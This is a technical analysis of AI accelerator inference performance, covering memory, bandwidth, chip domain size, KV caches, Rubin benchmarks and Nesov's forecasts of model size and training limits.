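The effect of memory is harder to isolate in the step from the B200 to the B300. Memory grew 1.5-fold and bandwidth stayed the same, but 4-bit arithmetic also became 1.5 times as fast and attention twice as fast, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), which carries Nvidia's text. AgentX shows the effect of memory directly. When running DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight B300s could keep about 43 million tokens of KV cache in HBM, compared with 22 million for eight B200s. The cache nearly doubled although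 memory grew by only half, because the model's parameters take up roughly 800 GB in both servers.

A larger cache saves work because agents resend the same long history at every step, and the server can skip processing any part still in its cache. With 384 sessions running, 91% of this history was still in the B300s' HBM. With only 196 sessions, the B200s had 73% in HBM and fetched most of the rest from the slower memory attached to the CPUs.

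The benefit was smaller per dollar. Quilici and colleagues found that the two chips had quite similar output per dollar, though the B300 produced somewhat more under heavy load. The benefit was also smaller per dollar for racks. According to Wccftech's *Here's how NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra is dominating long context DeepSeek workloads*, the research group LMSYS measured 1.53 times as much peak output per chip on a GB300 rack as on a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that owning and running a GB300 costs $2.36 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. At those costs, 1.53 times the output is only about 1.2 times the output per dollar. Nvidia claims up to 1.5 times for inputs of 128,000 tokens.

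Some of the gain from more memory doesn't require a new chip. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours. Adding a shared store of solid-state drives for KV caches raised output 3.7-fold, because 60% of the prefill work had repeated earlier work. But the baseline server kept caches only in HBM. Many of the AgentX systems already used CPU memory too, so a typical operator would gain less.

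### Eight chips against 72

The B200 in an eight-chip server and the GB200 in a 72-chip rack use the same generation of chip, with the same memory and bandwidth, so any difference between them comes mostly from how many chips are linked together. Patel and colleagues found that, on DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced slightly less than three times as many tokens as each chip in a server.

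The formula gives 2.5 for this case in 8-bit form. At 60 tokens a second, a Blackwell chip can read 133 GB per token. In a server, 84 GB of that is parameters, which leaves 49 GB for caches. In a rack, parameters take 9 GB per chip, which leaves 124 GB for caches. The rack's larger domain helps here mainly because each chip spends less of its reading time on parameters.

At 130 tokens a second, the advantage almost disappeared and the rack became the more expensive option per token. At that speed, so few requests can share the chips that the job fits inside an eight-chip domain. A small batch also uses fewer of the experts, so there is less memory reading to divide among the 72 chips.

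The size of the model matters at least as much as the speed. MiniMax M3, a 432-billion-parameter model included in AgentX, got its best results when each copy ran on just two B300s. Both kinds of eight-chip server did better per dollar than their rack equivalents, partly because the program that sends requests to the right chips became a bottleneck and no one had yet tuned the code that spreads this model over many chips. Racks may catch up as the software improves, but a model that fits on two chips has little to gain from being spread over 72.

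Kimi K3 is the opposite case because it needs more than one server with eight B200s. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that its parameters take up about 1,488 GB in 4-bit form. Eight B200s have at most 1,536 GB, which leaves almost no room for caches. In a GB200 rack, the parameters take up about 11% of the memory. Models of this size nearly require large domains, so it makes little sense to describe the benefit as a multiple.

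Much of Blackwell's gain nevertheless doesn't depend on the rack. The 12-fold gain per dollar on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, came from B300s outside a rack, which have an eight-chip domain like the H100s. If the H100s held the model in 8-bit form, each had about 30 GB free for caches. With the model in 4-bit form, each B300 had 263 GB free, nearly nine times as much, and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

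### Number formats and software

Hopper chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so when Blackwell uses 4-bit numbers, part of its lead comes from the format. In InferenceX v2, the GB300's maximum lead over the H100 was 100-fold when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and 65-fold when both chips used 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit format therefore contributed a factor of roughly 1.5, although the two maximums may have occurred at different speeds.

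Software can have much larger effects at high speeds. In speculative decoding, a small predictor guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the parameters can produce several tokens. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports that this technique cuts the cost on a GB300 from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens at 150 tokens a second per user, a factor of 21. It does not explain the 100-fold lead over the H100, because the H100s used the technique too.

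New chips also keep getting faster after delivery as their software improves. IT-Online reports that Nvidia's software made the GB200 up to five times as fast on low-latency work within four months. Patel and colleagues saw output per B200 double at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. They saw no change in the H200's output in one standard test, because its software was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. Software alone doubled Nvidia's output in another benchmark series, MLPerf Inference, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*.

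This makes it hard to tell from benchmarks when a gain occurred. If a rack reaches its full output only a year after delivery, a single hardware change shows up as several rounds of improvement. Comparisons made soon after a chip's launch also tend to understate what the hardware can do.

### Epoch AI's index

A calculated index avoids these differences in software. On 9 November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index for long-context agent requests. The index combines arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision number formats.

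Nexithon Technologies reports two of its results. A GB300 in a rack has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, and about 1.9 times that of a B300 in an eight-chip server. If these ratios rest on the same workload as the factors of 8 (H200 to GB300) and 2.2 (GB300 to Rubin), dividing them splits the gain into steps:

| Step | Main changes | Gain in capacity per chip | Gain per unit of peak 8-bit compute |
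|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | memory 1.76×, bandwidth 1.43× | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| H200 to B300 server | memory 2×, bandwidth 1.67×, links 2×, 8-bit arithmetic 2.5×, 4-bit numbers | 4.2× | 1.7× |
| B300 server to GB300 rack | domain of 72 instead of 8 | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| GB300 to Rubin | bandwidth 2.4×, links 1.7×, 8-bit arithmetic 3.5× | 2.2× | 0.6× |

According to the index, the H200's additional memory produced a 3.1-fold gain before Blackwell existed. Multiples measured against the H100 include this gain, so they overstate Blackwell's contribution. On a logarithmic scale, the H200's memory accounts for 35% of the 25-fold gain and the larger domain for 20%. The remaining 45% came with the new chip and can't be cleanly divided between memory, networking and arithmetic, because the chip improved all three at once.

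By this index, the larger domain that Nesov credits with Blackwell's gain accounted for a factor of 1.9 in the eightfold gain. Nesov's claim looks stronger for very large models such as Kimi K3 and weaker for small ones. Very long contexts also reduce the domain's share of the gain because they make caches large relative to parameters.

The fourth row departs most clearly from the earlier pattern, because inference capacity stopped growing faster than arithmetic. Rubin's inference capacity rose less than its 8-bit arithmetic speed, so it delivers about 37% less inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit compute than the GB300. In 4-bit arithmetic the gap is smaller, since Rubin is only about 2.3 times as fast as the GB300, almost the same as its gain in capacity.

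The 2.2 also depends on which bandwidth figure the index uses for Rubin. If it uses Nvidia's earlier target of 22 TB per second instead of the finished chip's 19.2, and capacity rises in proportion to bandwidth, the 2.2 would be too high and the correct figure would be about 1.9.

Benchmarks sometimes give much larger ratios than the index, partly because of memory capacity. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, an H200 in an eight-chip server has about 41 GB left for caches, while a GB300 in a rack has about 277 GB. That ratio of 6.8 is close to the index's factor of eight. The GB300's 41-fold lead per chip in AA-AgentPerf is about six times the memory ratio, probably because the benchmark requires speeds near the H200's limit and the H200 was less thoroughly tuned.

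In Epoch AI's check on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only half its calculated output, so the absolute numbers may be too high. The ratios between chips still hold if every chip falls short by a similar proportion. Hopper's trouble with Kimi K3 suggests that older chips fall at least as far short on large models, though they may come closer to their limits on small ones.

### How new chips spread through the installed base

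In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) applied the index to Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales and found that the installed base's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The range reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind buyers received.

Blackwell explains most of the gap between that figure and the 2.6-fold growth in peak compute. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the installed base's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its inference capacity, so they had 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak compute as the other chips. Google's Ironwood supplied another 14% of inference capacity.

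These shares also limit how much more the changeover can add. If the other half of the installed base matched Blackwell, inference capacity per unit of peak compute would rise by a factor of 1.46, and the changeover would add nothing more after that.

How long such a changeover can look like a trend depends on how fast buyers switch. Suppose installed peak compute grows 2.5-fold every year and no one retires old chips. Suppose also that a new design arrives with 3.2 times the inference capacity per unit of peak compute, the GB300's advantage over the H200. The new design makes up 20% of the computing power sold in the first year, 70% in the second and all of it afterwards.

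| Year | New design's share of installed peak compute | Growth in peak compute | Growth in inference capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2.5× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 47% | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| 3 | 79% | 2.5× | 3.4× |
| 4 | 91% | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| 5 | 97% | 2.5× | 2.6× |

Inference capacity grows faster than peak compute for five years, even though the design improved only once. Growth accelerates in the second year, which could be mistaken for a strengthening trend. By then, the new design has 47% of peak compute and 74% of inference capacity, almost exactly Blackwell's shares in mid-2026. The 4.6-fold growth that Li measured is therefore what we would expect near the peak of a single changeover.

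The end of the gain appears sooner in newly sold chips than in the installed base. In the example, capacity per unit of peak compute stops rising after year 3 for the chips sold each year. Epoch AI's sales figures already suggest this pattern. The inference capacity of quarterly sales grew 3.3-fold while their computing power grew 2.5-fold, so capacity per unit of compute rose about 1.3-fold, compared with 1.8-fold in the installed base.

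In the example, peak compute understates the growth in inference capacity during the Blackwell years, but it could overstate that growth after a switch to Rubin. If buyers switched entirely to Rubin in year 4, and peak 8-bit compute still grew 2.5-fold, inference capacity would grow only 2.1-fold.

### Measured results for Rubin

The cloud company CoreWeave published early Rubin results in July 2026, from a pre-production rack running DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ibarra and colleagues compared them with SemiAnalysis's measurements of the GB300 from the same month. At speeds of up to 100 tokens a second per user, Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. The ratio rose to about four at 200 tokens a second and 5.4 at 300, where the GB300 was at the limit of its range.

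Rubin's faster memory alone would allow 2.5 to 2.7 times as much cache per chip at speeds between 100 and 300 tokens a second. It does not fully explain the measured lead at higher speeds. Part of that lead may come from Rubin's chips exchanging fewer messages to pass the same data, which reduces the time spent on fixed delays. These delays matter most when batches are small.

Nvidia advertised a tenfold gain in its chart of the CoreWeave results, but the chart compared Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025. Rubin also costs more than the GB200, at an estimated $3.57 per chip per hour. When the GB200 ran current software, its cost per token was about 1.5 times Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and three times Rubin's at 200.

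Nvidia reported larger gains in its own tests. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reported up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agentic coding. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported a gain of more than ten times per kilowatt on Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens a second. That test used MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark that replays coding and office work. The Rubin result was still provisional.

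The details of that comparison suggest that hardware is not the main reason for the gap:

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 |

Rubin's lead per chip was 28-fold, yet both chips have 288 GB of memory and Rubin's bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high. The GB300s were serving 48 requests, one per chip. After loading Kimi K3, they had over 250 GB of HBM per request, while the Rubin system had at most 7.5 GB. The GB300s had room for more than 1,600 requests at 7.5 GB each, so memory capacity can't have limited them to 48. A more likely explanation is software that handles larger batches poorly. If so, better software could close much of the gap without new hardware.

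CoreWeave's twofold gain at moderate speeds is therefore a better guide to Rubin's hardware than the tenfold or thirtyfold figures, and it is close to Epoch AI's 2.2. But it comes from an older, smaller model with short texts. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to do better on long agent sessions and on models with trillions of parameters, and they expect its software to improve. However, Rubin's software starts out more mature than Blackwell's did, because Rubin can run code written for Blackwell, whereas engineers had to rewrite Hopper's code from scratch for Blackwell.

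## Whether models keep growing into larger memory

Doubling a 72-chip Blackwell domain raises requests per chip by only 6% for a 1.4 TB model, but more than doubles them for a 10 TB model. Larger domains therefore remain worthwhile only if models, or the texts they work on, grow beyond their present size. In 2026 Nesov estimated how large the biggest models could become in each year from 2023 to 2031 by comparing the largest model that year's hardware could serve with the best model size for that year's training compute.

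### The largest model that the hardware can serve

A model too large for one domain can run on several through pipeline parallelism. Nesov's limit comes from the time a request takes to pass through all the domains.

The target is 80 tokens a second for each user. Nesov assumes that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass through the model, so a pass may take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. Suppose that N domains form the pipeline, that parameters fill half of their memory and KV caches the other half, and that a chip needs t milliseconds to read its whole memory. At each stage the chips read all their parameters, which takes t/2. They read only 1/N of their caches, because the other requests are at other stages at that moment. For the whole pipeline, that adds up to

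N × t/2 + N × (1/N) × t/2 = (N + 1) × t/2

This must not exceed 37.5 milliseconds, so N can be at most 75/t − 1, rounded down to a whole number.

A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte. Half of a domain's memory therefore holds as many trillion parameters as the whole domain has terabytes, and the largest model, in trillions of parameters (T), is N times the domain's memory in terabytes. For the two main generations of Nvidia racks:

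- GB200: t = 24 ms, and 75/24 − 1 = 2.1, so two racks. 2 × 13.8 TB gives about 27T.
- Rubin: t = 13 ms, and 75/13 − 1 = 4.8, so four racks. 4 × 20.7 TB gives about 83T.

A Rubin rack has only 1.5 times the memory of a GB200 rack, but the limit triples because faster memory leaves time for twice as many stages. Higher bandwidth can therefore partly replace a larger domain. The 13-millisecond figure is based on Nvidia's earlier bandwidth target for Rubin. The finished chip takes 15 milliseconds, which still allows four racks but leaves no time to spare.

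The formula gives a limit of about 20T for the GB300, which is lower than for the GB200 even though the GB300 has more memory. Its bandwidth is the same, so reading the full memory takes 36 milliseconds and only one rack fits into the time limit. This drop comes from the assumption that the memory is always full. An operator could leave 84 GB of each GB300 empty and run the 27T model on two racks.

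The limits also depend heavily on the speed users expect. At 160 tokens a second, a pass can take at most 18.75 milliseconds, which lowers Rubin's limit from 83T to about 21T.

Nesov counts only the time spent reading memory, and real systems are slower. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* give an example with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. With the model in 8-bit form, generating each token requires reading about 42 GB, so eight B200s, which together read 64 TB per second, could in theory give a single user about 1,500 tokens a second. The fastest software reached 494, and the best conventional software reached 136. Most of the lost time goes to starting and synchronising thousands of small programs on the chips. These delays matter less when a pass may take 37.5 milliseconds, but Nesov's figures are still upper limits.

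### The best size for the training compute

For a given amount of training compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Nesov uses about 40 training tokens per parameter as the best ratio for an ordinary model, a figure taken from Meta's work on Llama 3. Mixture-of-experts models need more text per active parameter. Their sparsity is the ratio of total to active parameters. Nesov uses 120 tokens per active parameter at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30.

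For 2026, Nesov assumes training compute of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is three months on a 300-megawatt system at 40% utilisation. Training takes 6 × active parameters × tokens. With 120 tokens per active parameter, that is 720 × (active parameters)², so the best model has

√(1.3 × 10²⁷ ÷ 720) ≈ 1.3 trillion active parameters

and, at a sparsity of 8, about 10T in total. Its 160 trillion training tokens are within the 200 trillion tokens of different text and other data that Nesov thinks developers can collect.

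The data run short from 2027. The 2028 model would need about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. Nesov divides such a shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model, a rule loosely based on a 2026 paper. Under this rule, developers would train on the data 2.1 times and make the model 2.1 times as large.

| Year | Training compute | Active parameters | Best total size | Largest size the hardware can serve |
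|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17T | 1.3T | 1.3T (two H100 servers) |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53T | 4.2T | 1.3T (two H100 servers) |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9T | 7.2T | 27T (two GB200 racks) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3T | 10T | 20–27T (one GB300 rack or two GB200 racks) |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8T | 30T | 83T (four Rubin racks) |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9T | 240T | 442T (four 144-chip Rubin Ultra racks) |
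| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22T | 650T | 1,700T (three eight-rack Feynman systems) |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26T | 790T | 2,900T (four improved Feynman systems) |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48T | 1,400T | not estimated |

Each row lists the hardware Nesov expects operators to have in large numbers that year, usually a year after its release. The 2028 limit is based on twelve-layer memory stacks, so the reported switch to eight layers would lower it.

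Nesov concludes that from 2028 a lack of training compute will keep models smaller than memory allows, even at a sparsity of 30. Memory was the tighter limit in 2024, when the best model would have been more than three times too large for the servers of the time.

### What larger domains would add

These figures support much of Nesov's 2025 claim that Blackwell's gain would be a one-time gain. The GB200 rack raised the limit about twentyfold, and the best model fits within it in every later year. A 10T-parameter model takes 5 TB at 4-bit precision, so it fits even in a single GB200 rack.

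But fitting is a low standard, because a model also needs memory for caches. In one Rubin rack, the 30T model of 2027 would take up 15 of the 20.7 TB, leaving 80 GB per chip for caches. Doubling the domain to 144 of the same chips would leave 184 GB per chip, 2.3 times as much. That would be a second large gain, though much smaller than the tenfold gain that a 1.4 TB model got from the move to racks.

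A pipeline can provide part of this gain without a larger domain. Two Rubin racks in a pipeline also leave 184 GB per chip for caches, and a pass takes about 20 milliseconds, well within the limit, compared with 15 for the 144-chip domain. The pipeline would produce about 1.7 times as much output per chip as a single rack, and the larger domain about 2.3 times as much. Only the remaining factor of about 1.4 depends on the larger domain.

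The jump from 10T parameters in 2026 to 240T in 2028 makes the case for larger racks look stronger than it is. Before rounding, the best model size grows about 22-fold over those two years. Training compute contributes a factor of 3.9, the shortage of data 2.1, and the switch from a sparsity of 8 to 30 contributes 2.7. If developers kept the sparsity at 8, the 2028 model would have about 75T parameters, and four Rubin racks could serve it.

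The larger racks thus mainly let developers make models sparser. Nesov expects them to do this because most of the cost of serving a model comes from its active parameters and caches, so inactive experts add little to that cost if there is memory for them. By Nesov's figures, training is also about twice as efficient at a sparsity of 30 as at a sparsity of 8, if there is enough data. Models would then grow partly because the memory is available, so the table is not evidence that they need it.

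After 2028 the best size grows about 1.8-fold a year, but only because Nesov assumes training compute grows 2.2-fold a year. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, as in Nesov's earlier forecast of a slowdown, the best size would grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

### Disputed assumptions

The table is based on 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity per leading company at the end of 2025, rising to 10 gigawatts two years later. One reader cited an estimate of 5–6 gigawatts for the end of 2026, compared with Nesov's 3–4. Nesov replied that the higher figure includes data centres that cloud companies use to serve the models to their own customers, and that developers can't use these for training. The model sizes are not very sensitive to this difference. Halving the training compute would cut the 2028 estimate by about 40%.

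Another commenter pointed to Farseer, a newer formula for the best ratio of text to model size. It recommends relatively more text as compute grows, which would make the best models smaller. Nesov objected that the experiments behind Farseer used at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, though Nesov's own method extrapolates from its data to 2 × 10²⁹. The commenter answered that the older formula's errors follow a clear pattern even within the experiments' range. The outcome has only a modest effect on model size, because doubling the ratio would shrink the 2026 model by about a quarter and the 2028 model by 16%.

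Sparsity matters far more. The same commenter had argued for very sparse models, but became more open to lower sparsity for the largest ones because scarce data reduces the benefit of sparsity. Lower sparsity would move the 2028 estimate towards 75T. The commenter also suggested companies may have much more data than Nesov assumes, counting images, video and code from users. Twice as much data would lower the 2028 estimate to about 170T.

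Price could also keep models smaller. Nesov calculates that the 240T model would cost about 3.3 times as much per input token as the 10T model, because it has six times as many active parameters and 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin cuts the cost of each operation by a factor of only about 1.8. Developers would build the larger model only if customers would pay several times as much for better answers.

### How large models are today

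The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot check the table's figure for 2026. The largest openly available models in the benchmarks above, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, have 1.6 and 2.8 trillion parameters. Their developers have less training compute than the companies in Nesov's estimates, so these two models are a poor guide to the size of the largest models overall.

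*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* suggested that flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters might appear at the end of 2026, because Google's Ironwood pods of 256 chips have almost 50 TB of memory. The pipeline formula gives one pod a limit of about 49T parameters, so Ironwood would allow models of this size. Nesov later lowered the estimate for 2026 to 10T, which reflects training compute instead of memory.

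Researchers can estimate a model's size by testing how many obscure facts it can recall, because storing facts takes parameters and arbitrary facts can't be worked out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models from 27 vendors on about 1,300 questions about such facts. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in recall, while active size explained only 41%. Developers who want models to recall more facts therefore have a reason to add experts, even when few are active. But recall rises with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. The method gives only wide size ranges for closed models, partly because some refuse questions they could answer correctly.

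Past growth in training compute did not always produce larger models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* traces a change of strategy to 2023, when demand for chatbots far exceeded expectations. Serving models became a large part of the cost, so developers trained smaller models on more text than is optimal under the scaling formulas. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but by Patel and Singh's estimates the later model took 7.5 times as much compute to train.

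Better training data and designs can also shrink models. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the base version of its new model matches V4 Pro's base version in world knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. That comparison counts the 552 billion parameters in the main part of the new model but not the 196 billion in a supplementary lookup module. With both included, the new model is nearly half the size of V4 Pro. This is still a large saving in memory within a few months, and it weakens the assumption that better models must be bigger.

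### Spreading experts over several domains

Nesov's limits are based on the assumption that all the experts in a layer stay within one domain, but operators can spread them across several. DeepSeek designed its V3 model so that experts could sit on many eight-chip servers, with the slower network carrying data between them. If that worked equally well for the largest models, domain size would hardly matter.

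Delay is the main obstacle to spreading experts over several domains. Each layer has to send tokens to their experts and collect the results, which takes two exchanges per pass. If each exchange over the slower network took 100 microseconds, a model with 100 layers would spend 20 of its 37.5 milliseconds on them. A pipeline crosses the slower network only once per stage. Nesov accepts that experts could be spread this way but doubts that it would keep very large models fast and cheap enough.

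Measurements show that keeping more experts within fast links clearly helps. SemiAnalysis spread DeepSeek R1's experts over as many as 32 chips in a GB200 rack, but over only eight on B200 servers. For Kimi K2.5, a rack configuration with experts on up to 16 chips raised peak output from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens a second per chip. Neither test spread the experts over all 72 chips in the rack, so a larger domain would have done little for models of this size.

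The rack's advantage is smaller with the long texts of coding agents. SemiAnalysis measured the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.3 on nearly identical chips, with each user receiving 148 tokens a second. A B300 in an eight-chip server processed 9,932 tokens a second, while a GB300 in a rack processed 16,193, or 1.6 times as many. A million tokens cost $0.06 on the server and $0.04 on the rack.

### Longer texts, smaller caches

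Agents increase the demand for memory even when models stay the same size, because the history they resend grows with each step. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* adds that an agent may start several short-lived helpers at once, each with its own cache, so demand comes in bursts. According to SemiAnalysis, the median request in AgentX had about 140,000 input tokens by August 2026, compared with 8,000 in the firm's older standard test. Operators could in theory reuse stored caches for 99.2% of a typical request, but only if they have room to keep them.

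Meanwhile, developers have made the cache for each token far smaller. The table shows the resulting cache sizes for a text of 140,000 tokens, although the older models could not handle texts that long.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 140,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.7 MB | 660 GB |
| DeepSeek's first model | 389 KB | 54 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 328 KB | 46 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.5 GB |
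| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.12 GB |

Several techniques have shrunk the cache of keys and values that models store for earlier tokens. In GPT-3, each attention head, one of the parallel units that look back at those tokens, has its own keys and values. In Llama 3, groups of heads share them. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models instead store one compressed summary that all heads use, which Patel and Singh say makes the cache about ten times smaller than if each head had its own keys and values.

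V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, so the number of entries grows more slowly than the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2 and 27% of the arithmetic. V4.1-Flash lets several layers share the same entries and stores them in 4-bit form, which cuts the cache to a quarter of V4-Flash's. A million tokens now take up 0.89 GB, as much as about 2,300 tokens did in DeepSeek's first model. (These figures cover the part of the cache that grows with the text. Each layer also keeps a small cache of the most recent tokens.)

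The 437-fold reduction took less than three years, while the memory of Nvidia's chips grew 3.6-fold over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. For DeepSeek's models, then, the change in software increased the number of requests per chip far more than the change in hardware did.

On a server with eight B200s, the 748 billion parameters of V4.1-Flash take up 374 GB in 4-bit form. The remaining 1,162 GB can hold the caches of about 9,300 requests of 140,000 tokens each. With the cache of DeepSeek's first model, there would be room for only 21. A B200 in a server needs about 280 requests to keep its 4-bit arithmetic busy with a model that uses all its parameters for each token. V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion main parameters for each token, so it needs 34.5 times as many requests, or about 9,700. The server can therefore hold almost as many requests as it needs. This is an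 upper limit that leaves out network delays and the small local caches, but it suggests that more memory would hardly raise utilisation at this text length.

At a million tokens, the same server has room for only 1,300 requests, and memory is clearly the limit again. Smaller caches also make texts of this length practical, and DeepSeek presents V4 as a way to use them routinely. But for total memory demand to return to its old level, text length or the number of sessions would have to grow by the same factor as the cache per token has shrunk, and texts in SemiAnalysis's tests have become only about 17 times longer.

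The largest American companies do not publish their designs, so it is unclear how small their caches are. They have the same incentive as DeepSeek to shrink their caches, and they can copy the techniques DeepSeek has published.

### Moving caches out of HBM

V3.2 and several other recent models use sparse attention, which picks a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one. This reduces how much data a chip reads but does not by itself reduce how much it stores. Any earlier token might be needed next, so operators normally keep the whole cache in HBM, as LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) explains. *ESS* (2025), a paper by Baidu engineers, found that growing caches still limited the batch size of an experimental version of V3.2.

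Both groups proposed keeping most of the cache in the cheaper memory attached to the CPUs. A small component called the indexer selects the tokens the model will use, and only those tokens' cache entries have to be in HBM. SGLang, a widely used serving program, supports this for DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models, and its documentation reports no loss of accuracy.

vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes a version that moves entries out only when HBM fills up. It allowed GLM 5.3 to run with its full context of a million tokens on one server with eight H200s, which had been impossible before. Older hardware with too little memory thus gained an ability that would otherwise have required newer chips.

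The method only partly removes the limit. The indexer's own cache stays in HBM and grows with the length of the text, though only one in four layers of GLM 5.3 needs it. Each request also needs a fixed amount of HBM for the entries in use, so the method can reduce the number of requests that fit when texts are short.

CPU memory also works poorly as a replacement for HBM when a system has far too little HBM. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* covers ordinary offloading, in which a cache must return to HBM before its request can continue. This offloading works best when the CPU memory set aside for caches is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the cache space in HBM, because CPU memory also holds a copy of everything in HBM. H200 servers matched B200s in output per dollar with few users, but with many users the H200s depended so heavily on CPU memory that delays became unreasonable. Offloading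 also shifts demand to ordinary DRAM, which is in short supply too.

Adding HBM to a rack can still bring large gains. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro delivered up to 2.31 times as much output per dollar as a GB200 rack at medium speeds. The extra memory made room for a way of dividing the work that did not fit on the GB200. Operators often run each copy of a model on only some of a rack's chips, so the simple formula for requests per chip would not predict such a large gain for a model this small relative to the rack.

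## Whether more memory and bandwidth raise training compute

A rack that serves several times as many users per chip may not train a model any faster. Pretraining already keeps the arithmetic units of older chips fairly busy, so better memory can't reduce their idle time much. Reinforcement learning can gain more because the model has to generate text, as it does when serving users, before it can learn from that text. How far the gains in serving carry over to training depends mostly on how developers divide their chips' time between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

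### Why arithmetic limits pretraining

In pretraining, a chip uses each parameter it reads for thousands of tokens. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 A100s with batches of about 4 million tokens. The developers ran 64 copies of the model in parallel, so each copy processed about 65,000 tokens per batch. If each copy split these into 32 portions, a chip multiplied a block of 12,288 × 6,144 parameters by the data for 2,048 tokens at a time.

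In 16-bit form, that multiplication takes 309 billion operations and moves 227 MB to or from memory, which is about 1,365 operations per byte. An A100 needs only 153 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully used. The arithmetic therefore takes about nine times as long as the memory traffic, so faster memory would hardly shorten the multiplication.

Training also has to store data that inference does not need, including the optimiser state (running averages that determine how much to adjust each parameter) and activations (the intermediate results of each layer, which the chips use again to calculate the adjustments). With the most common optimiser, the parameters, their adjustments and the optimiser state take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.5 TB for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The roughly 16,000 H100s that trained it had 1,280 TB of memory. A large cluster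 therefore has plenty of room, as long as its chips divide the optimiser state instead of each keeping a full copy.

If activations don't fit in memory, the chips can discard them and recompute them later. Training takes two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from six to eight. Enough memory to avoid recomputation would therefore make training at most a third faster, and a developer can get that speedup only once.

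Links between chips mainly keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow. The chips have to combine their results, and a larger cluster has more results to combine.

### The predicted limit on training runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could become before moving data took up too much of the time. They assumed no run lasts longer than three months, because hardware and software soon become outdated. Under the scaling rule they used, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the work in one batch grows much more slowly. A larger run therefore needs more batches, and the cluster can finish each one sooner, as it must, only by spreading it over more chips. Each chip then has smaller matrices to multiply.

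Multiplying smaller matrices takes more memory and link traffic per operation. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data only to a quarter. Below a certain size, the chips wait for data, as they do in decode.

The two researchers built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a model among the chips and picks the fastest. They placed the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The table gives the limit in total operations for a three-month run.

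| Hardware | Ordinary model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| A100, eight-chip servers | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, eight-chip servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
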